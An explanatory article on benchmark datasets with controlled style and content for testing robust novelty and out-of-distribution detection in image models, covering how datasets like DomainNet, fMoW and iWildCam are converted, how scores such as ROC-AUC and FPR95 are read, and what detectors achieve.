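# Datasets with controlled spurious correlations for testing robustness and novelty detection

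## What do novelty, style and spurious correlation mean here?

Novelty detection is a machine learning task in which a program learns only from familiar examples, then decides whether each new example belongs to a kind absent from its training. Suppose a detector has learned from photographs and paintings of fruit, including bananas. It should flag a picture of a laptop as novel but not a sketch of a banana, even though it has never seen a sketch, because a banana is still fruit however someone draws it. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) use much the same example in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* and call the task robust novelty detection.

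The same demand applies to a self-driving car, which should hand control to its driver at a type of intersection it has never seen, but carry on past houses in an unfamiliar architectural style. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a detector that is trained on German streets and then has to work in Los Angeles, where the light and weather are different. An ordinary test set rarely shows whether a detector reacted to the new object or to something incidental in the picture. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they know the incidental features of every image, and in some of these they also control how strongly those features correlate with the objects.

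### Content, style and environment

Content means the factors that matter for the task, usually the class of the object. Style means the factors that should not matter, such as background, place or manner of depiction. Other authors write of core, semantic or invariant features for content, and of environmental or covariate features for style. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the division into a formula:

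x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

Here x is the image, z_inv its content (for a bird, the shape of beak and claws), z_e its style (the water behind the bird), and τ the unknown process that turns the two into pixels. Nobody observes z_inv and z_e separately. *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group as the fruit example, points out that no method can recover the two from unlabelled data without further assumptions or information.

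Environments supply the further information needed to separate style from content. An environment, which papers on domain generalisation call a domain, is a group of samples that share one style. The training set contains several environments, each with the familiar classes. Features that change between environments count as style and those that persist count as content, so the dataset's builder doesn't have to list the style factors. For example, nothing in a training set of photographs alone would show that the photographic look is incidental, but adding paintings makes that look vary between environments.

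Under this definition, the same factor can be style in one task and content in another. Smeu and colleagues adapt fMoW, a collection of satellite images, treating the continent as style and the building's function as content. An analyst trying to work out where an unlabelled image was taken would reverse the two. Their synthetic dataset, COCOShift, places cut-out objects on landscape photographs and treats the landscape as style, but in a side experiment they train a classifier to name the landscape, which makes it the content. The dataset's builder also chooses which classes are normal (present in training) and which are novel (appearing only at test time). In Smeu and colleagues' split of DomainNet, a collection of everyday objects depicted in six ways, the laptop is normal and the banana is novel.

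How well this definition separates style from content depends on how the data are grouped into environments. If the paintings showed mostly apples and the photographs mostly pears, the kind of fruit would also change between environments, and part of the content would be counted as style. Smeu and colleagues assume that style changes more than content between environments, though they consider this assumption helpful rather than strictly necessary. Mirzaei and colleagues object that many real datasets come from unknown environments and have no labels identifying each sample's environment.

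### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between style and content in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. If most pictures of waterbirds show water, a classifier can do well by recognising water, and may then classify a boat as a waterbird with high confidence.

A small numerical example shows why training favours such shortcuts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take it from the work on invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for predictors valid in every environment. Let E be a number that differs between environments, and generate three quantities in order:

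- X_inv, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance E²
- Y, the target, equal to X_inv plus noise of variance E²
- X_sp, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1

Predicting Y from X_inv gives a slope of 1 in every environment, but predicting it from X_sp gives a slope of 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is 0.67 where E = 1 and 0.95 where E = 3. A rule fitted to X_sp in one environment is therefore wrong in the other. Yet X_sp is the better predictor within either environment. At E = 3, it leaves an error variance of about 0.95, against 9 for X_inv. A method that only minimises training error will therefore rely on the spurious X_sp.

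In novelty detection, every training sample has the same label, "normal", so there are no separate classes for style to correlate with. The shortcut still appears because, according to Mirzaei and colleagues, the detector associates the dominant style of the training data with normality. It then flags familiar objects in a new style as novel and accepts new objects in a familiar style as normal.

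### Novelty, anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

Three related tasks share methods and often names. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by what each learns from and what it should flag.

Anomaly detection starts from a definition of normal and flags departures from it in content or style. A scratched machine part is an anomaly even if it is the right kind of part. Some authors allow a few abnormal examples in the training set. Novelty detection learns only from normal samples and flags classes absent from training. It does not have to tell the normal classes apart. For example, a researcher might train a detector on six of the ten handwritten digits and use it only to decide whether a test image shows one of the other four. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually begins with a classifier trained on labelled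 classes, which must still classify those correctly while rejecting inputs from outside them.

Tests of OOD detection traditionally take unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. This changes style and content together. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) criticize the standard large-scale benchmarks for this in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. The problem is one reason to want datasets that vary style and content separately.

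Researchers use these terms loosely, so a reader has to check a paper's set-up rather than its title. For example, the 2022 paper by Smeu and colleagues uses "anomaly detection" for what the same group called robust novelty detection a year later.

Researchers also disagree about whether familiar content in a new style should be flagged as novel. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some researchers left such samples out of the test and others treated them as OOD. They argue that treating them as OOD contradicts machine learning's aim of generalising beyond the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) agree in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of OOD detectors, arguing that a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. In support of the opposite view, the 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues mentions medical image classifiers, which should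 perhaps reject anything that departs from their training data, and game-playing systems not designed to transfer to another environment. Robust novelty detection, by definition, flags only new content. That suits tasks where people expect the system to cope with changes in style, but it would be the wrong rule for a cautious diagnostic tool.

### Four combinations of style and content

Style can be seen or unseen, and content can be known or new. Smeu and colleagues (2022) assign a task to each combination. The examples use the fruit detector.

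| Style at test time | Content at test time | Example | Right response | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Known | Photograph of a banana | Accept | Ordinary learning, where test data resemble training data |
| Unseen | Known | Sketch of a banana | Accept | Domain generalisation |
| Seen | New | Photograph of a laptop | Flag | Novelty detection, OOD detection, open-set recognition |
| Unseen | New | Sketch of a laptop | Flag | Robust novelty detection |

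Open-set recognition is closely related to OOD detection, but its tests usually hold out some classes from a single dataset instead of adding a second dataset.

Ming and colleagues call the photograph of the laptop a spurious OOD input, meaning that its style is familiar but its content is new. Such an input is hard for a detector that relies on style to flag. The same detector may correctly flag the sketch of the laptop, which they call a non-spurious OOD input, but only because of the pencil lines. To detect this reliance on style, a test of robust novelty detection has to include sketches of bananas as well as sketches of laptops.

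The four cells simplify a continuum. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) splits each image's features into a semantic and a covariate part, measures the distance from each part to its nearest counterpart in the training set, and divides each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 subsets instead of four cells.

Many of these papers call a change of style "covariate shift" and new content "semantic shift". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same, and semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training. But Wang and colleagues define semantic shift with the distribution of inputs held fixed, which is hard to reconcile with new classes, because they bring new images.

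### Unseen styles and new proportions

A builder can test against a change of style in two ways. One is to bring in styles that the training set lacks, as when the fruit detector meets sketches. Smeu and colleagues call this covariate shift, and their main results use it. The other is to keep the old styles and change their shares. The training set might hold 95 photographs for every 5 paintings, and the test set equal numbers of both. This is sub-population shift, and the same authors report it in an appendix, with a test set balanced across the landscapes already present in training. (A change of shares also changes the distribution of inputs, so the textbook definition of covariate shift covers both tests. The contrast here depends on the narrower use.)

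The two tests probe different weaknesses. Under sub-population shift, unlike in the test with an unseen style, the detector has seen at least a few examples of every style, so a failure points to the imbalance. Scoring also differs. According to Yu and colleagues, work on sub-population shift mostly reports the result for the worst group, which is usually small, while work on domain generalisation reports the average.

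### How to read the scores

A detector gives each test sample a score. Here a higher score means "more novel", although some papers use the opposite direction. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random novel sample scores higher than a random normal one. For example, if three novel samples score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four normal samples score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 12 pairs of one novel and one normal sample. The novel sample at 0.9 scores higher than all four normal samples, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 score higher than three each. The novel sample therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 83%. Chance is 50%, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to rank normal samples as more novel.

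ROC-AUC needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare but can hide a problem with style. Smeu and colleagues average ROC-AUC over test environments, so sketches are compared only with other sketches. A detector that added the same amount to every sketch's novelty score would get the same result. In use, with one threshold for all images, it would flag sketches of familiar objects, such as bananas, as novel. The "full-spectrum" tests in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark pool familiar content in old and new styles before computing ROC-AUC, so the same fault lowers the result.

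FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the familiar inputs, so lower is better. With only four normal samples, keeping at least 95% means keeping all four, so the threshold must lie above 0.7. The detector then accepts the novel samples at 0.6 and 0.4, which are two of the three, giving an FPR95 of 67%. One normal sample with a high novelty score is enough to raise FPR95 this far even when the ROC-AUC is respectable.

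The name can be misleading because Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class. Their version is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the seven scores above, a threshold that catches all three novel samples also flags one of the four normal samples, or 25%.

### The detectors

Most of the detectors work on the output of a feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector of numbers. A detector can succeed only if this vector contains enough information to separate known from new content. The vector normally contains information about style too, and the distance between two vectors does not show whether content or style caused the difference.

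Three common detectors need only the vectors of normal samples, without class labels:

- k-nearest neighbours (kNN) measures how far a sample lies from the k closest training vectors and treats a large distance as a sign of novelty.
- Local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the space is around a sample with how crowded it is around the sample's neighbours, so a sample in a relatively empty spot scores high.
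- A one-class SVM (support vector machine) fits a boundary around most of the training vectors and scores a sample by its position relative to that boundary.

Four others, all of which Ming and colleagues compare, start from a trained classifier:

- Softmax confidence is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- The energy score combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes, before their conversion into probabilities, into one number that should be lower for familiar inputs.
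- The Mahalanobis distance treats the training vectors of each class as a Gaussian cloud and measures how far a sample lies from the nearest centre, allowing for the spread of the cloud in each direction.
- Gram matrices record which of the network's internal features respond together, and the score rises when an image produces combinations outside the range found in training.

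## How is a domain generalisation dataset turned into a novelty detection test?

Researchers build domain generalisation datasets to find out whether a classifier trained in some styles still recognises the same classes in another. Each image therefore has two labels, one for its class and one for its environment. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes five datasets in common use:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Environments |
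|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four older photo collections |
| Office-Home | 15,500 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photos |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four camera-trap locations |
| DomainNet | 596,006 | 345 | Clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch |

The two labels identify the content and style of every image, but nothing in the datasets is labelled novel because their usual test contains only familiar classes. Smeu and colleagues (2022) found no dataset with both environment labels and anomalies, so they made one by labelling some classes of an existing dataset as anomalous. The same group later did this with DomainNet and fMoW.

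### The conversion

The builder needs no new images, only a new grouping of the old ones. The procedure that Smeu and colleagues used in 2023 has four steps:

1. Split the environments into seen and unseen styles. At least two must be seen, so that style varies in training.
2. Split the classes into normal and novel.
3. Train the detector on normal classes in seen styles only. Merge these classes into one group and hide their labels.
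4. Test the detector on normal and novel classes together, in the unseen styles. Compute ROC-AUC for each unseen style and average the results.

In DomainNet, for example, the training set contains photographs and paintings of laptops (a normal class) but no images of bananas (a novel class). The detector is then tested on sketches of both and should give the banana sketches higher novelty scores.

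Images of novel classes in seen styles are excluded from training, but they can be used in a second test set where the styles are familiar. If a detector reaches a ROC-AUC of 60% in both seen and unseen styles, the change of style has not lowered its score, and the classes themselves are hard to tell apart. If it reaches 90% in seen styles and 60% in unseen ones, the change of style is the more likely cause of the lower score.

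### Three converted datasets

| | DomainNet | fMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Kind of object | Function of a building or site | Kind of animal |
| Style | Manner of depiction | Continent | Camera |
| Seen styles | Real, painting, clipart, infograph | Europe, America, Asia, Africa | Some of the cameras |
| Unseen styles | Sketch, quickdraw | Australia | Other cameras |
| Normal classes | 172 | 31 | Two groups of classes |
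| Novel classes | 173 | 31 | One group of classes |
| Training images | 142,026 | 55,288 | Not reported |
| Test images in unseen styles | 242,886 | 3,469 | Not reported |

In DomainNet, "real" means photographs and "quickdraw" means rough doodles. Smeu and colleagues also set aside 35,313 images in seen styles for testing and 17,753 for validation. With the training images and the unseen-style test images, these account for 437,978 of the 596,006 images in the full dataset. Most of the other 158,028 are probably images of novel classes in seen styles, which can't go in the training set. Making half the classes novel therefore removes about half the potential training data.

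fMoW has the opposite problem. Its training set is large, but the test in an unseen style has only 3,469 images for 62 classes, or about 56 per class. Australia is also the only unseen environment, so the "average over test environments" is a single number. It can't show whether a detector that copes with Australia would cope with another continent. The seen-style test and validation sets have 13,817 and 6,911 images.

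Other researchers use fMoW with a different definition of style. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes the version in WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, as varying in time as well as region. A detector's results on the two versions therefore measure different things, even though the satellite images come from the same source.

iWildCam consists of pictures from camera traps, which differ in lighting, background and vegetation. Smeu and colleagues (2022) divided its classes by their label numbers. Classes numbered below 125 formed two normal groups, and the rest formed one anomalous group. They kept only cameras with enough images from all three groups, then tested on normal and anomalous animals from cameras absent from training.

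If some cameras had photographed only anomalous animals, a model could have identified the anomalies from the background alone. The filter on cameras prevents this, but it also makes the dataset less realistic, because animals live in particular places and not every camera in the wild records every group.

### How to divide the classes

Smeu and colleagues split the classes of DomainNet and fMoW at random into normal and novel, which often separates similar classes. In fMoW, "airport", "airport terminal" and "runway" are normal, while "airport hangar" is novel. Similarly, "multi-unit residential" is normal and "single-unit residential" is novel.

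Some of DomainNet's divisions between normal and novel classes are harder to defend. "Mug" is normal but "cup" is novel, and "police car" is normal but "car" is novel, although a police car is a car. "Nose", "ear" and "moustache" are normal but "face" is novel, and most drawings of a face include a nose. A detector that treats such a drawing as familiar is scored as wrong, even though its answer is fairly reasonable.

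These overlaps lower the best score a detector can realistically reach, whatever the image style. They also make a low score hard to interpret. With a standard feature extractor, detectors score between 50 and 53% on DomainNet's unseen styles. The cause could be the change to sketches, or the random split could require distinctions that the detectors would also miss in photographs.

The alternative to a random split is a semantic split, which assigns whole families of classes to either the normal or the novel group. COCOShift, a synthetic dataset by the same authors, treats food as normal and electronics and kitchenware as novel, a split chosen to make the groups very different. A semantic split gives clearer labels but an easier task, and it can introduce a new shortcut. If every normal class were an animal and every novel class a vehicle, a detector could succeed by detecting fur. A random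 split makes it less likely that one broad property separates the groups.

The cut at label 125 in iWildCam is reproducible, but it is neither kind of split, because the rule doesn't ensure that the anomalous animals look different from the normal ones or similar to them.

A builder could repeat a random split several times and report the spread of results, to depend less on a single draw. This would take little compute for detectors that run on fixed feature vectors, since the feature extractor needs no retraining. Smeu and colleagues instead list one fixed split for each dataset. Their full class lists let other researchers reproduce the test exactly and see which pairs of classes are questionable.

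### Which styles to hold out

The same dataset gives different tests depending on which styles the builder withholds. For example, sketches and quickdraw doodles are both line drawings, mostly without colour or background. If the builder withholds both, the detector has to extrapolate from photographs, paintings, clipart and infographics to a style unlike any of them.

In an earlier workshop paper from the group, *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) used almost the reverse division. They trained on sketches, quickdraw doodles and photographs, then tested on paintings, clipart and infographics, and called this version DomainNetNovelty. The training data therefore includes both bare line drawings and photographs, and paintings and clipart arguably lie somewhere between the two. Readers need to check which styles were held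 out before comparing two results "on DomainNet".

Instead of choosing one style to be unseen, a dataset builder can hold out each style in turn. *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (2025) does this with Kurcuma, a collection of kitchen utensils in seven environments that include synthetic images, clipart and real photographs, and reports the average ROC-AUC over the seven target environments. Holding out each style in turn shows whether a method works across styles or only for one convenient style, but it requires a separate training run for each held-out style.

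The same paper also makes a much simpler test from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by changing the background colours and testing on a background absent from training. The builder knows exactly what has changed, so a failure is easy to trace. But a result on coloured backgrounds is unlikely to show much about how a method handles the difference between a photograph and a sketch.

The training set can include a few examples of the "unseen" style. For instance, *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the machine-sound datasets of the DCASE challenges from 2022 to 2024, where each machine's training set has 990 normal recordings from a source domain and 10 from a target domain. The test set has 50 normal and 50 anomalous recordings from each domain.

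The ten target recordings make this a test of sub-population shift, since the target style is rare in training instead of absent. Unlike those of DomainNet and fMoW, the test set covers familiar and unfamiliar content equally in the common and the rare style, so researchers can compare all four combinations directly. The unfamiliar content also differs, because it is an abnormal sound from a familiar machine, not a new kind of machine. In the terms used here, this is anomaly detection.

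### What the detector may know

Hiding the class labels keeps the task within the definition of novelty detection. The 2022 conversion of iWildCam was less strict because Smeu and colleagues first used class labels to train networks to tell the two normal groups apart, then ran detectors on the resulting features without labels. The networks never saw an anomalous animal, but they learned which differences between normal animals mattered. Smeu and colleagues also tried pretraining that needs no class labels. The two kinds of pretraining use different amounts of information, so a table comparing their results needs to distinguish them.

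Environment labels can also make a comparison between detectors unfair. A plain kNN detector ignores them, while Stylist, the method that Smeu and colleagues proposed together with their converted datasets, uses them to find and discard features that vary between environments. A gain over kNN therefore reflects both the labels and the method. When comparing ways to select features, Smeu and colleagues separate those that use environment labels from those that don't, which helps show what the labels contribute.

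Whether the builder should supply environment labels depends on the intended use. Someone who runs a network of camera traps knows which camera took each picture, but many image collections have no such labels. Smeu and colleagues suggest future work on reducing the need for environment labels, perhaps by discovering the environments automatically.

The split also doesn't control what a pretrained feature extractor has already learned. The extractor may have trained on thousands of pictures of bananas, including sketches, before the builder declared bananas novel and sketches unseen. Smeu and colleagues require an extractor that has "seen" the known content, the new content and the styles, so they don't treat this as a leak. "Novel" and "unseen" are therefore relative to the detector's own training set. A good score on a converted dataset doesn't show that a system would recognise an object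 that was new to every part of it.

### Class proportions

The conversion assumes that every seen environment contains the normal classes, but the proportion of each class can differ between environments. If airports make up 30% of the European training images and 10% of the African ones, a feature that equals 1 for an airport and 0 for anything else averages 0.3 in Europe and 0.1 in Africa. A method that discards features that vary between environments might discard this one, even though it depends only on content.

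Smeu and colleagues checked for this problem by resampling their datasets so that every environment had the same mix of classes. ROC-AUC stayed the same or rose slightly, by 0.87%. This is reassuring for their datasets, where the class proportions differed little before resampling, but it doesn't show what would happen if they differed a lot. Resampling also requires class labels, which the detector isn't supposed to have, so Smeu and colleagues left their main experiments unbalanced.

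The mix of classes in the test set also affects the score. Suppose a detector ranks novel images of wind farms above normal images 90% of the time, but novel images of prisons only 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the ROC-AUC is 75%. If wind farms make up four fifths of the novel images, it rises to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%, even though the detector and the style are the same. A difference in score between two continents can therefore come from differences in what people have built there, and balancing the training set won't remove it.

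### Datasets that do not fit

Several well-known datasets already vary background and object. Smeu and colleagues considered three of them but rejected each for a different reason, and converted DomainNet instead.

Waterbirds places birds on backgrounds of land or water. Smeu and colleagues count two environments in it, one for training and one for testing, but their method needs at least two for training. Regrouping the images wouldn't solve this, because training on both backgrounds would leave no unseen background for the test.

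The Backgrounds Challenge tests how far image classifiers depend on backgrounds. It labels each image's content but not its style, so someone building a novelty detection test can't sort the images into environments. The images also contain unlabelled secondary objects from the same set of classes as the main objects. A picture labelled with a normal class might therefore have a novel object in the background, which would leave the detector with no correct answer.

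MetaShift is hard to convert because its annotations name nearly every object in an image, usually three or more, and the same object can be content in one image and environment in another. If "sofa" is used both as a class and as the setting for pictures of cats, a picture of a cat on a sofa belongs to two content classes. Smeu and colleagues found only 2,159 images without conflicting annotations. When they also required that no label serve as both content and environment, 281 remained.

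The objection about secondary objects also applies to some extent to fMoW. A satellite image of an airport is likely to include both a hangar, which is a novel class in the authors' split, and a runway, which is a normal one. fMoW meets the other requirements because it has environment labels and enough images. But it lacks the clean separation of content that the authors required of the Backgrounds Challenge, and this was also part of why they built a synthetic dataset.

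### Full-spectrum OOD detection

Yang and colleagues, who introduced full-spectrum OOD detection in 2022, wanted the same behaviour from a detector but built their tests by combining whole datasets instead of regrouping one. Each of their three benchmarks has four parts: images like those in training, familiar classes in a new style, "near" OOD images and "far" OOD images. The detector should accept the first two and reject the others.

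The digits benchmark uses 60,000 MNIST images for training. The familiar test images are 10,000 more MNIST digits, 26,032 photographed house numbers and 9,298 digits from the USPS collection. The house numbers and USPS digits count as familiar digits in a new style. The near-OOD images are letters and items of clothing on backgrounds similar to MNIST's. The far-OOD images show textures, objects and scenes.

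A second benchmark, for objects, starts from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It adds pictures of the same classes from ImageNet, with five ImageNet categories matched to each class, and corrupted CIFAR-10 images as another change of style. A third benchmark simulates a hospital setting. A classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in 4,944 chest X-rays from one source and is then tested on X-rays from two others. Bone X-rays and COVID-19 CT scans serve as near-OOD images.

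This design is more flexible than the conversion because it doesn't require a dataset with several environments. Yang and colleagues also report how well a detector's scores separate familiar images in the old style from familiar images in the new one. A detector that ignored style should do no better than chance at this. The converted datasets would allow the same comparison, but their usual score doesn't include it.

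A weakness of the digits benchmark is that style and new content don't vary independently. It has house-number photographs of familiar digits but none of anything new. In DomainNet, by contrast, both normal and novel classes appear as sketches, so a detector can't separate them by drawing style alone. The X-ray benchmark has a related flaw. All 375 chest X-rays from the other two sources are positive for COVID-19, so a change of hospital always comes with that diagnosis.

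The mix of datasets also affects the score. About 78% of the familiar test images in the digits benchmark are in a new style, and house numbers alone make up 57%. If a researcher pools all the familiar images, the score depends mainly on how the detector handles house numbers.

### Open domain generalisation

In open domain generalisation, unlike the other designs, the system must classify every familiar object and label the rest "unknown". *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning* (Shu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) defined the task. Let C be the set of all classes that appear in at least one training environment. The test environment has an unseen style and may contain classes both inside and outside C. The system has no access to test images during training, not even unlabelled ones.

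The training environments may each contain different classes. The split of PACS that Shu and colleagues published shows how far this can go:

| Environment | Classes |
|---|---|
| Training 1 | Dog, elephant, guitar |
| Training 2 | Dog, giraffe, horse |
| Training 3 | Elephant, giraffe, house |
| Test | All six of these, plus person |

Only "person" is an unknown class. Dogs appear in two training styles but guitars in only one, so the training data provide no way to separate the features of guitars from those of that style. This is an extreme case of unequal class proportions. On a similar split of Office-Home, Shu and colleagues found much lower accuracy for classes present in one training environment than for those present in two or three.

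Another test uses DomainNet as the target. The training environments are three other datasets: product pictures from online merchants, computer-generated images of objects, and a general object recognition collection. The test keeps the 23 DomainNet classes that also occur in training and adds 20 others, chosen at random, as unknown classes. The styles and class lists both differ because the datasets come from different sources, which is closer to how someone might gather training data in practice.

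A milder variant, which *Generalizable Decision Boundaries* (2023) calls open set domain generalisation, keeps the same classes in every training environment. This variant is the closest to the conversion described above. Merging the known classes and hiding their labels would turn it into a test of robust novelty detection.

| | Converted dataset | Full-spectrum OOD detection | Open domain generalisation |
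|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels in training | Hidden | Used | Used |
| Styles in training | At least two | One main source in the original benchmarks | Several |
| Classes in each training style | The same normal classes | The same, with only one source | May differ |
| New content at test time | Held-out classes in the unseen styles | Images from other datasets | Held-out classes in the unseen style |
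| Required answer | Novelty score | Novelty score | Class name or "unknown" |

Open domain generalisation also needs a threshold, because the system has to give a definite answer. For methods without a built-in way to reject unknown classes, Shu and colleagues set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the classifier's confidence on validation images from the training environments. A classifier that is less confident about everything in a new style will then reject familiar objects along with unknown ones.

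## How well do detectors do on the converted datasets?

The earliest of these results come from iWildCam, with every test image taken by a camera absent from training. In 2022, Smeu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, in several ways and ran eight detectors on the feature vectors from each version. The detectors included kNN, LOF, a one-class SVM and principal component analysis (PCA), which measures how unusual an image is along the main directions of variation in the training data.

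The table gives the mean ROC-AUC in per cent. The last column, calculated from the individual scores, leaves out PCA.

| Training of the network | Labels needed | Mean of eight detectors | Mean without PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | None | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary training | Class | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| Fish | Class and environment | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| IRM | Class and environment | 66.8 | 67.1 |
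| LISA | Class and environment | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| MoCo v3 | None | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| EA-MoCo | Environment | 71.7 | 72.3 |

Ordinary training minimises the network's average error in telling the two groups of normal animals apart. Fish favours changes to the network that reduce the error in all environments at once. IRM is invariant risk minimisation, introduced earlier. LISA blends selected pairs of training images, such as two of the same class from different cameras.

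Smeu and colleagues conclude that training with environment labels makes detectors more robust. For LISA and EA-MoCo, the figures support this with or without PCA. For Fish and IRM, the evidence is much weaker, because PCA scored only 40.4 after ordinary training and between 55.6 and 67.7 after every other kind of training. Without PCA, IRM's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.8, and Fish falls slightly behind ordinary training.

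The choice of detector mattered about as much as the training. kNN scored 73.2 on features from a network with random weights, higher than its 66.9 on LISA's features. An untrained network's features capture little more than colours and textures, so some simple property of the pictures may separate the new animals from the familiar ones. If the new animals were mostly active at night, for example, their pictures would be darker.

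### How EA-MoCo pairs images

MoCo v3 makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it differently. It then trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and to give other images different ones. EA-MoCo, short for "environment-aware MoCo", pairs each image with one from another camera instead:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, on images from all the training cameras.
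2. Use the compressed versions to measure the distance between every two training images.
3. For each image, pick another camera at random and take the closest image from that camera as its partner.
4. Train the network to give an altered copy of the image and its unaltered partner similar vectors. The rest of the batch serves as the dissimilar examples.

Ideally, a picture of a deer is paired with a picture of a deer from another camera. The two then share content but not style, so the network learns to ignore the surroundings. However, the procedure doesn't check that both pictures show the same kind of animal. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole picture, and vegetation often fills more of it than the animal does, so the closest image from another camera could be the one with the most similar bushes.

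EA-MoCo beats ordinary training by 8.7 points, the gain that Smeu and colleagues highlight. But plain MoCo v3, which uses no environment labels, accounts for 7.4 of those points. EA-MoCo's pairing adds the other 1.3 on average. It helped six of the eight detectors but lowered kNN's score by 1.9 points and LOF's by 7.4. kNN on plain MoCo v3 had the best single score in the study, 78.9. The published table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether a second training run would also show a gain of 1.3 points.

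Smeu and colleagues chose each detector's settings, such as the number of trees or bins, to maximise its ROC-AUC after ordinary training. This favours the baseline, so the comparison probably understates what the other kinds of training can do. Computing a ROC-AUC also requires labelled anomalies, so someone who has only normal images couldn't choose settings this way and might get lower scores.

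### DomainNet and fMoW

The networks above were all trained on iWildCam's own images. When Smeu and colleagues used networks pretrained on a different dataset, the mean fell to 63.8 for MoCo v3 and 61.2 for an ordinary ResNet, barely above the mean for random weights.

Their 2023 study depends on this kind of transfer. Smeu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ran detectors on its features for DomainNet and fMoW. These are the scores before any attempt to remove style from the features:

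| Detector | DomainNet | fMoW |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 50.4 | 46.9 |
| LOF | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| kNN | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| kNN on normalised vectors | 52.5 | 41.9 |
| kNN+ | 51.1 | 58.0 |

Normalisation scales every vector to the same length before the detector measures distances. kNN+ also normalises, but it first fine-tunes the network so that images of the same class get similar vectors.

The rows for LOF and kNN+ match in all six numbers, including the two columns for results after feature selection, even though these are different detectors using different features. The same two rows differ on the synthetic COCOShift data. The most likely explanation is a transcription error, but the table doesn't show which row is wrong. The error doesn't affect the range of scores on either dataset, because other detectors have the highest and lowest scores.

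### Scores below 50%

A detector that scores 41.9 tends to rank normal images as more novel than novel ones. Its scores reflect a real difference between the two groups, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give 58.1, about as good as LOF. But knowing to reverse them would require labelled novel images, which the task rules out.

kNN can produce such a result when novel images look more typical than normal ones. Suppose many training images show open land. A picture of a crop field, which is a novel class in fMoW, then has close neighbours in the training set and gets a low score. A zoo is a normal class, but zoos vary a lot, so a new one may lie far from every training image and get a high score. The detector measures how unusual a picture is, and an unusual picture need not show a new class.

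Normalisation lowered kNN's score on fMoW by 17 points, apparently because the length of the vectors carried much of the useful signal and their direction was misleading. On DomainNet, normalisation raised the score by 1.9 points, so there is no general rule for whether to normalise.

### Can a test near chance rank methods?

On DomainNet, all the detectors score within 2.1 points of each other and within 2.5 points of chance. The error from sampling test images is small. If about half of the 242,886 test images are novel, the standard error of a chance-level ROC-AUC is roughly 0.1 points. For fMoW's 3,469 images it is about 1 point, so the score of 41.9 is much further below chance than sampling error would explain.

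The choice of classes adds a much larger uncertainty. Suppose a detector's score varied between novel classes with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over DomainNet's 173 novel classes would then have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the average over fMoW's 31 would have one of about 2.7. Part of this error cancels when two detectors are tested on the same classes, but a lead of one or two points on a single random split is still weak evidence that the same detector would lead on another.

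The order would also have little practical value, because the best detector on DomainNet scores 52.5. This means it ranks a novel sketch above a normal one in about 53 out of 100 pairs.

### Why are the scores so low?

Weak features are one possible cause. They explain part of the result on DomainNet, where the best of the larger feature extractors raises kNN from 50.6 to 65.1, but not the result on fMoW, where three large models trained on images and text do no better than ResNet-18.

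The random class split and the change of style are two other possible explanations. Separating them requires scores for the same classes in a familiar style, but the table for DomainNet and fMoW covers only unseen styles. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) made this comparison on other datasets in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*. They trained detectors on normal images in one style, tested them on that style and on new ones, and averaged the results over three runs.

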